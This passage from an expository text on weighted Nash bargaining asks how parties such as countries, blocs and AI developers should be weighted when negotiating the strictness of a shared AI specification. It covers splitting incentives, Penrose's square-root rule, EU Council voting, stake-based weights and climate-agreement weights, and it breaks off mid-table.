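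Group size matters in this model because larger groups get more turns, but it does not affect a group's total share in the model of Sethi and Yoo (2024), *Group bargaining*. There, two groups divide a fixed surplus, and each must ratify the deal by a majority or supermajority of its members. A group's total share rises with the majority needed for ratification. In what appears to be an earlier version, Sethi and Yoo concluded that smaller groups extract more and that dictatorships therefore have an innate advantage over democracies, but the published result does not support that conclusion.

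The University of Utah's *rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates the effect of a high ratification threshold with a treaty between the United States and Mexico, which needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators. Mexico could not win ratification by favouring a bare majority of the states, which limited its ability to play them off against one another. A high threshold also reduces inequality within the group. Delegation, by contrast, lowers the group's total and makes its division more unequal, because members who cannot influence proposals accept less.

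As a prediction, this model counts against the idea that a large population makes a country a stronger negotiator. It is less informative about specifications, because members in the model receive separate shares of a surplus, whereas a strictness level applies to a whole country and cannot be granted to only 51 per cent of its citizens. The model also does not settle whether an arbitrator should give larger groups more weight.

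### How weight can depend on size

Chae and Moulin derive a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α. The family covers the range between equal and proportional treatment and extends beyond it. A simplified derivation, for groups that divide one unit of money, shows what consistency, invariance and monotonicity conditions can each contribute.

1. Consistency makes it possible to give each size a weight. Suppose some groups leave with their agreed shares and the rest divide what remains in the same proportions as before. The ratio between two groups' shares then cannot depend on who else was at the table. If only size matters, this ratio can be written as f(c)/f(d) for groups of c and d members, with f(1) = 1.
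2. Invariance links the weights of different sizes. Suppose the division stays the same when every group becomes k times as large. Then f(kc)/f(k) = f(c)/f(1), so f(kc) = f(k) × f(c).
3. Monotonicity rules out irregular weights. The second condition alone would allow a group of three to have less weight than a group of two. If a larger group never has less weight than a smaller one, f(c) must be c^α for some α of zero or more.

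To see why the third step works, define α by f(2) = 2^α. For any whole number m, c^m lies between two neighbouring powers of 2. By monotonicity, f(c^m) and c^(mα) both lie between the weights of these two powers, so they differ by a factor of at most 2^α. Since f(c^m) = f(c)^m, taking the m-th root shows that f(c) and c^α differ by a factor of at most 2^(α/m). This factor approaches 1 as m grows, so f(c) = c^α.

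The only remaining choice is how much weight a pair has relative to a single person. Equal weight gives α = 0, and the paradox appears in full. Twice the weight gives α = 1, and about 1.41 times the weight gives α = 1/2, the square-root rule that some theorists of representative voting favour.

### The effect of splitting

Consider a constituency of n people with a weight of n^α. If it divides into k equal parts whose citizens all have the same preferences, each part has a weight of (n/k)^α. Their total weight is

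k × (n/k)^α = k^(1 − α) × n^α.

Splitting a constituency into k equal parts therefore multiplies its total weight by k^(1 − α), and merging k equal constituencies divides their total weight by the same factor. The table shows the effects of merging B and C when A is the only other party, and of splitting one constituency.

| α | Payoff of B and of C after merging | Total weight after splitting in two | Total weight after splitting in ten |
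|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | × 2 | × 10 |
| 1/2 | 0.293 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.333 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2 | 0.400 | × 0.5 | × 0.1 |

Under square-root weights, splitting in two raises a constituency's total weight by 41 per cent. In the negotiation over strictness, these weights lead to a level of about 0.69. If P split into two countries of 700 million people each, with the same preferences, the level would rise to about 0.75. Q could respond by splitting in two as well, which would lower the level to about 0.68.

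Splitting a constituency into unequal parts also increases the total weight. If P released a territory of only 5 million people, P and the territory together would have about 5.8 per cent more weight than P had before, although the territory contains less than 0.4 per cent of P's population. Under any rule with α below 1, smaller constituencies have more weight per person.

As long as α is below 1, a constituency can keep gaining weight by splitting further, until each citizen is a separate party with a weight of 1. If all four constituencies split this far, the strictness level would be 0.81, the same as under weights proportional to population. Real countries will not break up to influence a specification, but the example suggests that a square-root rule is stable only if something else keeps the parties together.

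Only weights proportional to population are neutral to every merger and split, even if the rule can use weights that aren't a power of population. Let w(n) be the weight of a constituency with n people. Neutrality requires that w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b) for all whole numbers a and b. Adding people one at a time then gives w(2) = 2w(1), w(3) = 3w(1) and, in general, w(n) = n × w(1).

This argument assumes that everyone in the constituency has the same preferences. In a divided constituency, neutrality also depends on what the representative maximises. Suppose again that 70 per cent of P's citizens want more strictness and 30 per cent want less, and that weights are proportional to population. If P splits into one country for each camp, the level after the split is 0.58. If P's representative maximised the geometric mean of the citizens' gains, the level before the split was also 0.58, because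 population weights then give the same result as bargaining among individuals, wherever the borders are. If the representative maximised the arithmetic mean, the split lowers the level from 0.68 to 0.58. If the representative maximised the median citizen's gain, the split lowers it from 0.81 to 0.58.

With median representation, the agreement also depends on where borders are drawn, so proportional weights do not protect against gerrymandering. P has 980 million citizens who want more strictness and 420 million who want less. If P were split in two, one half could contain all 420 million of the minority and 280 million of the majority. Its median citizen would want less strictness, so the weight of 700 million people would shift to that side. The agreement would then be at 0.42, compared with the 0.58 that all the citizens would reach if they bargained individually.

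### Firms and their subsidiaries

A company can split much more easily than a country. Suppose AI developers negotiate a specification and each has a weight equal to the square root of its number of users. A developer with 100 million users has a weight of 10,000. If it moves them to 100 subsidiaries with 1 million users each, every subsidiary has a weight of 1,000 and the group has a total of 100,000, ten times the original weight. Under equal weights, the same split would multiply the developer's weight by 100.

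The organisers could treat all companies with the same owner as one party, but they would then have to decide what counts as ownership. Two developers might each own half of a joint venture, or one might hold 40 per cent of another. Weighting each company by its number of users makes most of these decisions unnecessary, if the subsidiaries want what the parent wants and nobody counts the same user twice.

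### Blocs of states

Suppose ten states want a stricter specification and three other parties want a more lenient one. If the ten states form a bloc and every party has equal weight, the agreement is at s = 1/4. If the ten negotiate separately, it is at 10/13, or about 0.77. Even one departure from the bloc raises s to 2/5, because two of the five parties then want a stricter specification. The states that stay in the bloc benefit as much as the one that leaves.

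Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model such departures in *Bargaining and membership*. Each member of a group decides whether to stay or to bargain alone, and the Owen value determines the payoffs. If members change their decisions one at a time, and only when they benefit, they always reach a point where nobody wants to change again. The party groups of the European Parliament, which inspired the model, usually do not act as single agents because their members are free to follow different policies. A bloc of states could work the same way if its members coordinated their positions but signed separately.

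The members of a coalition can keep their separate seats and still agree on how to share the proceeds. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* summarises earlier work which found that such an agreement leaves the division unchanged when utilities are linear. Imai then considers three players who divide one unit of money, two of whom have square-root utility. Without a coalition, the Nash solution gives the two risk-averse players 1/4 each. If a single representative with square-root utility bargains for them, they get only 1/3 between them.

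They do better if they keep both seats and sign a contract that gives one of them an amount proportional to the square of their joint share. This player's utility is then linear in the joint share, which makes the player a tougher negotiator, and the pair gets 2/3. If the constant of proportionality is 0.6, for example, this player gets about 0.27 and the other gets 0.40, both more than 1/4. The player who proposes the contract can also write it so that the partner gains nothing from the coalition. The result requires that members can commit to the contract in advance, which sovereign states may find difficult.

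A bloc can also gain influence by having an alternative of its own. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the Nash solution to cases where whole coalitions can walk away. They still maximise a product of individual gains, which may be weighted, but require that no coalition receive less than it could obtain by itself. If B and C could get 0.8 together without A, they would receive 0.4 each and A would receive 0.2. If they could get only 0.6, the alternative would not change the result, because an equal division already gives them 2/3 together. Two governments that could run a shared specification without the others would gain more from a good alternative than from a merger.

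Bargaining as a group may also change what the members ask for. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about which agreements are best and do not know how resolute the other side is. All of them favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because the response to such an offer reveals how far the other side will go and so reduces disagreement within the group. These offers also increase the risk that the talks fail. If this applies to blocs of states, a merger could change the terms of a shared specification and also make agreement on one less likely.

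### Inflated membership

Proportional weights remove the incentive to split but create one to exaggerate numbers. In an example from Vidal-Puga's model, two players get one unit if they agree, and each expects 1/2. Player 2 then forms a group with a third person who contributes nothing. The group has two of the three people, so it makes two thirds of the proposals and gets 2/3 of the unit. Player 2 keeps 7/12 of the unit and the recruit gets 1/12.

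Vidal-Puga does not consider this a mistake, and quotes Hart and Kurz's remark that someone who has to check with a spouse may bargain better because the other side must convince two people. In a negotiation over an AI specification, a better test of whether a person should count is whether the specification will affect them. A child who contributes nothing to a country's economy passes this test, but an invented citizen or a duplicate user account does not.

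A constituency gains more from overstating its population when α is larger. If it overstates by 10 per cent, its weight rises by 10 per cent under a proportional rule, by 4.9 per cent under a square-root rule and not at all under equal weights. A smaller α therefore gives parties less reason to inflate their membership but more reason to split. The better choice depends on whether the organisers can check for inflation or for splitting. Proportional weights are fairly safe for states because a census makes it hard to invent citizens. For firms, the organisers would need a measure of users that an outside auditor can confirm, since a developer can create accounts even more easily than subsidiaries.

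## Weighting by population: equal, square-root or proportional

Only weights proportional to population are neutral to mergers and splits, but neutrality is only one possible aim. Some people want countries to count as equals, and others want every citizen to have the same influence. Most of the debate about these aims concerns voting councils and has focused on three rules: equal weights, weights proportional to the square root of a constituency's population n, and weights proportional to n.

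| Constituency | Population | Equal | Square-root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,400 million | 0.250 | 0.568 | 0.776 |
| Q | 340 million | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.188 |
| R | 60 million | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.033 |
| S | 5 million | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.003 |

Each citizen's weight is their population's weight divided by its size. A citizen of S therefore counts 280 times as much as a citizen of P under equal weights, and about 17 times (√280) as much under square-root weights. Under proportional weights, all citizens count the same.

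Each rule has a rough counterpart in practice. The UN General Assembly gives every country one vote. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, calculate that voting weights in the EU Council under the Treaty of Nice were roughly proportional to n^0.48, close to the square root. In the US Electoral College, each state has two votes plus a number proportional to its population.

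### Countries or people

The argument for equal weights takes countries as the unit of concern:

1. The parties to the agreement are countries, and each signs or refuses as a single body.
2. Countries have equal standing, whatever their size.
3. A party's weight should reflect its standing.

The argument for proportional weights starts from people:

1. A specification matters because of its effects on people, and a country gains nothing apart from what its citizens gain.
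2. Each person's gain matters as much as anyone else's.
3. A representative of n people who combines their gains faithfully should therefore count n times as much as a representative of one.

Each weight can be read as a party's chance of dictating the outcome, as in Anbarci and Sun's lottery. Equal weights correspond to drawing one of the four countries at random, which gives S one chance in four. Proportional weights correspond to drawing one of the 1,805 million people at random and letting that person's country dictate, which gives S one chance in 361.

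The argument for equal weights is weakest at its third premise. S can already refuse any text, just as P can, and this veto expresses its equal standing. It isn't obvious that equal standing also requires S's gains to count as much as P's. A defender of S could reply that a veto is worth little to a country whose weight guarantees it only 0.3 per cent of its best possible gain.

Equal weights can also be justified by their effects on individual people. Beisbart and Bovens (2007), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*, examine councils that vote on proposals. They find that if everyone in a constituency always wants the same thing, maximising total benefit requires proportional weights, but an egalitarian ideal requires equal ones. People in a unanimous constituency benefit whenever it gets its way, so people in different constituencies benefit equally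 only if their constituencies get their way equally often.

The same conflict arises in bargaining. Suppose the four representatives negotiate many clauses like the one on strictness. Each constituency is unanimous on every clause and equally likely to want more strictness or less, independently of the others. On each clause, a citizen gains the combined weight of the constituencies that agree with them. Their own constituency always agrees and each of the others agrees half the time, so the expected gain is w + (1 − w)/2, where w is the weight of their own constituency.

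| Rule | Expected gain of a citizen of P | Expected gain of a citizen of S | Average over all citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Square-root | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Proportional | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A constituency with no weight would have an expected gain of 0.5, so S's citizens get almost nothing from their weight under the proportional rule. The average rises because P has most of the people. Someone who cares about equality between people therefore has to decide what should be equal. Equal weights make people benefit equally if countries are unanimous. The square-root rule was meant to give people equal influence instead.

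### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 to give every citizen the same chance of casting a decisive vote. In his model, the citizens of each constituency vote yes or no, and their delegate then casts the majority's vote in a council. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) give the calculation in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*.

Let a constituency have n = 2k + 1 voters. One voter decides the delegate's vote only if the other 2k voters split evenly. If they vote independently and each is equally likely to choose yes or no, all 2^(2k) combinations of votes are equally likely. The number of combinations with exactly k yes votes is (2k)!/(k! × k!), so the probability of an even split is

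(2k)!/(k! × k! × 2^(2k)) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. With three voters the exact probability is 1/2, and with 101 it is about 0.08. If all citizens voted, a citizen of S would have about one chance in 2,800 of deciding their delegate's vote, and a citizen of P about one in 47,000. P is 280 times as large as S, but a citizen of S is only about 17 times as likely as a citizen of P to decide their delegate's vote.

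A citizen's influence on the council is the chance that their vote decides the delegate's vote, multiplied by the chance that the delegate's vote decides the council's. The first chance is proportional to 1/√n, so the second must be proportional to √n for citizens of every population to have equal influence. If the second were proportional to n instead, citizens of P would have about 17 times as much influence as citizens of S.

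The rule applies to a delegate's chance of being decisive, which can differ greatly from the delegate's weight. With square-root weights, P has 57 per cent of the total and wins every simple majority vote alone, so the other three delegates are never decisive. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2, in which the last member can never change the result and the other three are equally powerful. In a large council without a dominant member, weights and chances are roughly proportional.

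Gelman and colleagues' main objection is that people don't vote as if they were tossing coins. If they did, the winning margin, as a share of the vote, would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5) as constituencies grew, and elections in large constituencies would be extremely close. In P, the standard deviation of the number of yes votes would be about 19,000 out of 1,400 million.

To test this, Gelman and colleagues compared winning margins with the number of voters in US presidential elections, state by state, from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, whereas Penrose's model predicts −0.5. Margins also declined only slightly with the number of voters in elections to the US Congress and state legislatures, and in national elections in Europe. When the researchers removed national swings from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random between states,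 the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly as predicted. So the model fails because real voters respond to the same recessions and scandals, which move whole states and countries together.

Gelman and colleagues find that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to n^(−0.9), and conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair". If the same pattern held in the four constituencies, equal influence would require P's delegate to be decisive about 160 times as often as S's. That is much closer to the proportional ratio of 280 than to the square-root ratio of 17, although P is far larger than any electorate in the data.

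### Agreement within countries

Penrose wanted to equalise influence, whereas Barberà and Jackson looked for the weights that maximise total benefit when delegates vote for or against a proposal. These weights also depend heavily on how much citizens within a country agree. Barberà and Jackson assume that opinions in different countries are independent. If citizens care about the issue equally strongly, the best weight for a country is then the expected number of citizens who agree with its delegate's vote minus the expected number who disagree. If 62 per cent of a country favours a proposal and 38 per cent opposes it, the difference is 24 per cent of the population. The total weight of delegates voting for the proposal minus the total weight of those voting against it estimates how many more people in the whole union want the proposal than don't.

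Their smallest example has countries with populations of one, one and three. Each person gains 1 if the vote goes their way and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the three people in the largest country form their opinions independently, they all agree a quarter of the time, which gives a surplus of three. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives a surplus of one. The expected surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, as they could with equal weights, and the expected total benefit is 1.75. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the largest country would decide everything and the total would be 1.5.

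If the three people always agreed, their surplus would be 3, and proportional weights would be best. Letting the largest country decide would then produce a total of 3, while one vote per country would produce 2.5.

Real countries are somewhere in between, and Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into blocks. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks form their opinions independently. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population. With blocks of a million people, P would have 1,400 blocks and S five, and P's weight would be about 16 times S's. If instead every country has the same number of blocks, so larger countries have larger blocks, the best weights are proportional to population and P's weight is 280 times S's.

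Barberà and Jackson doubt that either version describes Europe. Luxembourg and Malta probably have more than one block each, but fewer than the largest countries, which suggests weights between those given by the two rules. The weights in the Treaty of Nice were closer to the first version. Weights calculated for blocks of a million people explain 96 per cent of their variation, compared with 81 per cent for population alone.

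The surplus also depends on whether the delegate listens to the population. If a dictator's votes are unrelated to what citizens want, they don't indicate how many people would benefit. Barberà and Jackson's rule would therefore give a large country with such a delegate less weight than a smaller country whose delegate is responsive. This problem would arise if unelected governments helped negotiate an AI specification, and a census could not solve it because it doesn't measure how responsive delegates are.

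Weights are usually the result of a political compromise, so it is useful to know how much a departure from the best ones costs. Kikuchi (2022), in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, ranks any two sets of weights for a council with many members. Welfare is the number of people who wanted the council's decision minus the number who did not. Opinions are correlated within groups and independent between them. If group i has population sᵢ and weight aᵢ, the ranking depends only on

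c = (s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ) / √((s₁² + … + sₙ²)(a₁² + … + aₙ²)).

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of populations and weights, and it equals 1 when the weights are proportional to population. When it is higher, welfare is at least as likely to reach any given level, and the council is less likely to decide against the majority of all citizens.

Four constituencies are too few for the theorem, but they illustrate the index, which is 0.63 for equal weights and 0.97 for square-root weights. If S had the same weight as R, twelve times its proportional share, and all other weights were proportional, the index would still be 0.999. Giving a very small country extra weight therefore reduces the total very little, so objections to it have to rely on equality between citizens.

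Kikuchi also considers the case where all citizens form their opinions independently, as Penrose assumed. Square-root weights are then best if each group casts its whole weight for its majority's choice, because they compensate for leaving out the group's minority. If each group instead divides its weight between yes and no in the same proportions as its citizens, proportional weights are best.

### Decisions about levels

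These results all concern a choice between two options. A strictness level can instead take any value between 0 and 1, and Kurz and colleagues modelled such choices. Each citizen has an ideal level and prefers levels closer to it, and each representative adopts their citizens' median ideal. The council then chooses the weighted median of the representatives' ideals, which no other level can defeat in a weighted majority vote.

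A citizen's influence within their own population is now proportional to 1/n, not 1/√n, because the citizen has one chance in n of being the median. The same is true if influence means the effect of taking part at all. If ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one supporter of low strictness who abstains shifts the median by 1/(2(n + 1)) on average. For citizens of different populations to have equal influence, a representative's chance of determining the council's decision must therefore be proportional to n.

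The weights that achieve this are still proportional to the square root of population if all citizens' ideals are independent and come from the same distribution. The median of a large sample varies less than the median of a small one, so the representative of a large constituency is usually near the political centre, where the council's decision will be. If one constituency is four times as large as another, its representative is twice as likely to be at the centre. Giving that representative twice the weight as well makes them decisive about four times as often as the smaller constituency's representative.

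This advantage disappears if opinion divides along national lines. Suppose each citizen's ideal has an individual component and a component shared by the whole country. The individual components largely cancel out in the median of millions of people, but the shared component doesn't. The representatives' ideals then vary by about the same amount in large and small countries, so equal influence requires proportional weights.

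Very little shared opinion is enough to bring the required weights close to proportional to population. In a version of the model with normal distributions, the variance of a representative's ideal is πσ²/(2n) + τ², where n is the population size, σ² is the variance of the individual component of opinion and τ² is the variance of the shared component. If τ² is zero, P's representative is about 17 times as likely as S's to be near the centre. If τ² is one millionth of σ², the advantage falls to about 1.15, and P needs about 244 times the weight of S. Kurz and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they simulated decisions with the populations of the US states and the EU countries.

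In a council with few members, weights proportional to population may not make influence proportional. A council with weights of 49, 46 and 5 per cent works exactly like one with three equal votes, because any two members have a majority. In their 2018 paper, Kurz and colleagues therefore set a target for power instead of weight, and measure power by the Shapley value. If delegates join a coalition in random order until it has enough votes to win, a delegate's Shapley value is the probability of being the one whose arrival makes the coalition win. If citizens of the same country share some opinions, fair representation requires Shapley values proportional to population.

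Kurz and colleagues add that if citizens were interchangeable, nobody would have reason to object to redrawing borders to make constituencies equal in size, and there would be no question of how to weight them. Countries resist this because their citizens share a history, laws and industries, which are also reasons to expect them to share opinions.

### From voting to bargaining

In a vote, extra weight matters only if it turns a losing side into a winning one. P would win every simple majority vote with 57 per cent of the weight, so raising its share to 78 per cent would give it no more power. Under Nash bargaining, if the strictness clause holds, any increase in P's weight moves the agreement a little, provided the other weights shrink in proportion. Most of the probability theory needed to analyse equal influence in voting is therefore unnecessary in bargaining.

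Let pᵢ be the share of citizens in constituency i who want more strictness and gain s, while the rest gain 1 − s. Suppose the representative maximises the geometric mean of their gains, s^pᵢ × (1 − s)^(1 − pᵢ). The exponents of s in the weighted product then add up to w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ for m constituencies, and since the weights sum to one, the agreement is

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

If one citizen of a constituency with nᵢ people changes sides, pᵢ changes by 1/nᵢ and the agreement by wᵢ/nᵢ. The effect on the agreement is the same for every citizen only if weights are proportional to population. The calculation doesn't depend on whether opinions are independent. A similar argument applies to other gain functions, because each citizen's gain enters the weighted product with an exponent of wᵢ/nᵢ.

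The square root in Kurz and colleagues' model comes from the advantage of being near the centre when a council decides by majority. It has no counterpart in the formula above. There the agreement is a weighted average, so a representative of a moderate population has no more influence than one whose citizens all want the same thing.

Penrose's argument carries over if each representative ignores the minority at home and adopts the majority's gain. One citizen's change of mind then has an effect only when the constituency is evenly split, and it moves the agreement by the constituency's entire weight. The expected effect is therefore the weight multiplied by the chance of an even split. If voters choose by coin toss, this is proportional to wᵢ/√nᵢ, so square-root weights give every citizen equal influence. Under the pattern that Gelman and colleagues found in real elections, equal influence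 would require weights proportional to about n^0.9.

Whether square-root weights are right for bargaining therefore depends on how representatives treat disagreement among their citizens. If representatives follow the majority, the square root is right only if citizens' opinions are independent, which the election data contradict. Independence makes no difference if representatives use the geometric mean.

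The argument from total benefit supports proportional weights in yes-or-no votes, but it does not carry over to bargaining. In a vote, a council that wants the largest total benefit should side with the larger group, and proportional weights help it to do so. A bargaining solution moves only part of the way towards the larger group. In the example with many clauses, proportional weights give an average gain of 0.82, but giving P all the weight would raise it to 0.89. Anyone who wants the largest sum of gains should therefore maximise the sum directly and give up the assurance that every party gains something. The better arguments for proportional weights in bargaining are equal influence and the match with a negotiation among individuals.

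### A voting rule behind the talks

In *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*, Laruelle and Valenciano model committees that seek consensus but could also vote. They replace the unanimity requirement in Nash's theory with an arbitrary voting rule. The rule can affect the agreement even if the committee never votes, because it determines which members could pass a proposal without the others' support.

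Laruelle and Valenciano conclude that a voting rule is "neutral" between constituencies of different sizes only if it gives each delegate bargaining power proportional to the size of the constituency. They also suggest, without a full model, that this bargaining power may equal the delegate's Shapley value. Kurz and colleagues point out that a neutral rule would then make Shapley values proportional to population, the same target they reached from equal influence.

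If all four representatives must sign, the last to join always completes the coalition, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. By this measure, a unanimity rule gives S as much bargaining power as P. The rule would not produce population weights, so the representatives would have to agree explicitly to use them.

No voting rule for these four representatives could be neutral either. In a committee of four, a delegate who is ever decisive has a Shapley value of at least 1/12. S has about 0.3 per cent of the population, so it would have either no power or at least 30 times its share. Larger committees can come much closer to neutrality. Kurz and colleagues studied the EU when it had 28 members. They found that, with opinions fairly divided between countries, aiming for Shapley values proportional to population brought citizens' influence up to 20 times closer to equality than the best rule that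 sets weights as a power of population.

### The double majority in the EU Council

The EU eventually counted both countries and people. Under the Treaty of Nice, a proposal needed 255 of 345 weighted votes, with weights that favoured small countries. Poland's leaders later invoked Penrose's square root in negotiations to replace it. The proposed EU Constitution required the support of 55 per cent of the countries, representing 65 per cent of the population. Barberà and Jackson note that it also required a blocking minority to include at least four countries, so three large countries could not block a proposal by themselves. The Constitution never came into force, but the Treaty of Lisbon kept the double majority.

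The population test favours large countries, and the count of countries protects small ones. Barberà and Jackson expected the population test to matter more often in the EU, but the count of countries can matter a great deal in a body with few members.

If the four constituencies adopted both thresholds without the clause about blocking minorities, a text would need the support of three of the four representatives. P would have to be one of them, because the other three have only 22 per cent of the population. P and R could not impose their choice of strictness clause on Q and S, because together they have 81 per cent of the people but only half of the countries.

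P is decisive whenever it joins third or fourth, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. If these values were the bargaining weights, a citizen of S would count about 93 times as much as a citizen of P, compared with 280 times under equal weights. Lowering the first threshold to half of the countries would reduce the ratio to about 31, but P and R could then outvote Q and S on strictness without bargaining.

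## Weighting by stake

Population weights count all citizens equally, even if a specification could cost one of them a livelihood and barely affect another. Someone who objects to this might want a party's weight to depend on its stake in the agreement. The word "stake" has several meanings, though, and they can favour different parties:

- **Intensity:** how much a constituency would gain or lose from the agreement.
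- **Contribution:** how much money, computing power or data it has put into the AI system.
- **Exposure:** how much harm the AI system could do to it.

Suppose Q has supplied 70 per cent of the money and computing power behind a system, P 20 per cent, and R and S 5 per cent each. If these shares are the weights, the strictness level is s = 0.25. Now suppose R's hospitals and power grid depend on the system, so that R faces 50 per cent of the expected harm, P 30 per cent, Q 15 per cent and S 5 per cent. If the shares of expected harm are the weights instead, s = 0.80.

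### Intensity

The symmetric Nash solution is scale invariant, so it does not depend on how much more one party cares than another. If P's gain is 100s instead of s, the agreement is still s = 0.5. A difference in how much the parties care can affect the agreement only through the weights or the disagreement point.

The solution does reflect which issues matter most to each party. Suppose A and B negotiate two clauses with strictness levels s and t. A gains 3s + t, so it cares three times as much about the first clause, and B gains (1 − s) + 3(1 − t), so it cares three times as much about the second. The Nash solution is s = 1 and t = 0. Each party gets its way on the clause it cares about more by conceding the other, and gains 3, whereas setting both levels at 0.5 would give each a gain of 2. Multiplying all of A's gains by 100 would not change this trade, so a party gets no extra consideration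 for caring intensely about everything.

Weights can also reflect how much each population has at stake. Under population weights, the four representatives agree on s = 0.81. If the clause matters ten times as much to each citizen of Q as to anyone else, and Q's weight is multiplied by ten to reflect this, s falls to 1,460/4,865, or about 0.30.

Weighting by intensity, taken far enough, turns Nash bargaining into the utilitarian rule. If all gains are in a common unit, Brangewitz and Gamp's method for finding weights can be applied to the agreement with the largest total gain. As long as every party gains from that agreement, it is also the weighted Nash solution with weights proportional to the parties' gains there. In the circle game with A's gains doubled, for example, the largest total gives A 1.79 and B 0.45. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, in the same proportion as those gains, lead to the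 same agreement, while equal weights give A 1.41 and B 0.71. Since these weights depend on the agreement they are supposed to select, someone who has a common unit and wants this result could instead add up the gains and choose the agreement with the largest total.

### Exposure

A party that would suffer badly without an agreement usually gets less from Nash bargaining, because it needs the agreement more. Suppose A and B divide one unit with equal weights, and failed talks would leave A at −0.4 and B at 0. The surplus is 1.4, and each party gains half of it, so A ends up with −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3 and B with 0.7.

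A gets 0.5 again if its weight w satisfies −0.4 + 1.4w = 0.5, which gives w = 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. In general, if A would lose h without an agreement, it gets (1 − h)/2 under equal weights and needs a weight of (0.5 + h)/(1 + h) to get half.

| A's loss without an agreement | A's share with equal weights | Weight A needs to get half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
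| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the last row, A gives up the whole unit just to avoid the harm. An arbitrator who thinks this is unfair could raise A's weight, or keep equal weights and calculate A's gain as if its disagreement utility were 0. The second option gives A 0.5, which it would still accept because its actual disagreement utility is −1.

With a strictness clause, the effect of exposure depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose the four representatives have equal weights and R is the exposed party.

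1. Any shared specification, however lenient, prevents a loss of 0.4 that R would otherwise suffer. R's gain is s + 0.4, and the agreement falls from s = 0.5 to about 0.43. R wants a strict specification and gets a more lenient one because it is vulnerable.
2. The specification prevents the loss only in proportion to its strictness. R's gain is then 1.4s, and the agreement stays at 0.5.
3. A lenient specification is worse for R than none, perhaps because it would open R's market to systems that R now bans. R is then in the same position as P's hard-to-please delegate, and with a gain of s − 0.2 the agreement again rises to about 0.56.

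Exposure therefore helps R only if the agreement could cause the harm. If the harm comes from having no agreement, an arbitrator who wants to protect R has to do so deliberately. In the first case, R's exponent would have to be 1.8 times everyone else's to bring the level back to 0.5.

### Measuring stakes without measuring utility

To set weights by intensity, someone has to judge how much more the agreement matters to one person than to another. Nash designed his method to avoid such comparisons, because preferences over gambles do not give two people's utilities a common unit.

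A defender of stake weights can reply that the organisers could use an observable proxy, such as money paid or the number of hospitals that use the system, instead of measuring utility. The weighted solution would still be scale invariant, because changing the units of a party's utility would not change its weight. This answers the technical objection, but a rule that gives R twice the weight because it has twice as many hospitals at risk still involves a judgement about whose losses count. The judgement is at least public, and the parties can argue about it before they know what it implies for each clause.

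Each proxy also has its own problems. The organisers could measure intensity by asking how much each constituency would pay for its preferred specification, but rich people can pay more for the same benefit. If utility is the logarithm of income, a person with ten times the income would pay ten times as much for the same increase in utility.

Contributions are easier to audit, and rewarding them may encourage parties to fund safety work. But they depend on what a party can afford, so a wealthy party could buy control of the specification. Data is particularly awkward because a firm may count a billion people's writing as its own contribution, even though the writers are not represented in the bargaining.

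The organisers could measure exposure by counting users or estimating the expected harm. A count of users leaves out bystanders, such as pedestrians near a driverless car, and an estimate of harm depends on forecasts that the parties will dispute. Weighting by exposure would also reward a government with more weight for deploying AI systems without safeguards of its own, because doing so would increase its exposure.

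The organisers also have to know whether a proxy is a total or an average. National income and total expected harm already reflect population size, so multiplying them by population would count it twice.

### Weights in climate models

Climate negotiations raise similar questions, since countries differ in how much they pollute, what it would cost them to stop, and how much they would suffer from warming. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) compares several sets of weights in a model with 12 world regions and a 100-year horizon.

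1. Each region decides whether to sign an agreement.
2. The signatories choose the emission cuts that maximise their total payoff. Every other region maximises its own.
3. The signatories use money transfers to divide their gains according to the weighted Nash solution. The disagreement point is a world where every region acts alone.

Besides equal weights, Yu and colleagues try five alternatives. They weight each region by its patience (a region that discounts the future less can wait longer), its emission cuts, the cost of those cuts, its GDP, or the inverse of its benefit from lower emissions. Emission cuts and their costs measure contribution. The inverse of the benefit gives less weight to regions that expect more damage from climate change, which is the opposite of weighting by exposure. Yu and colleagues choose it to represent bargaining power, since a vulnerable region is more eager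 for a deal.

The table gives the transfers if all 12 regions signed, in trillions of dollars at present value. A minus sign means the region pays.

| Region | Patience | Emission cuts | Cost of cuts | Inverse benefit | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −6.4 | −5.7 | −3.3 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| Japan | −7.8 | −12.2 | −12.6 | −11.7 | −8.9 |
| EU and EFTA | −12.5 | −13.6 | −12.3 | −12.6 | −8.1 |
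| Other high-income | 2.6 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Rest of Europe | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Russia | 3.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
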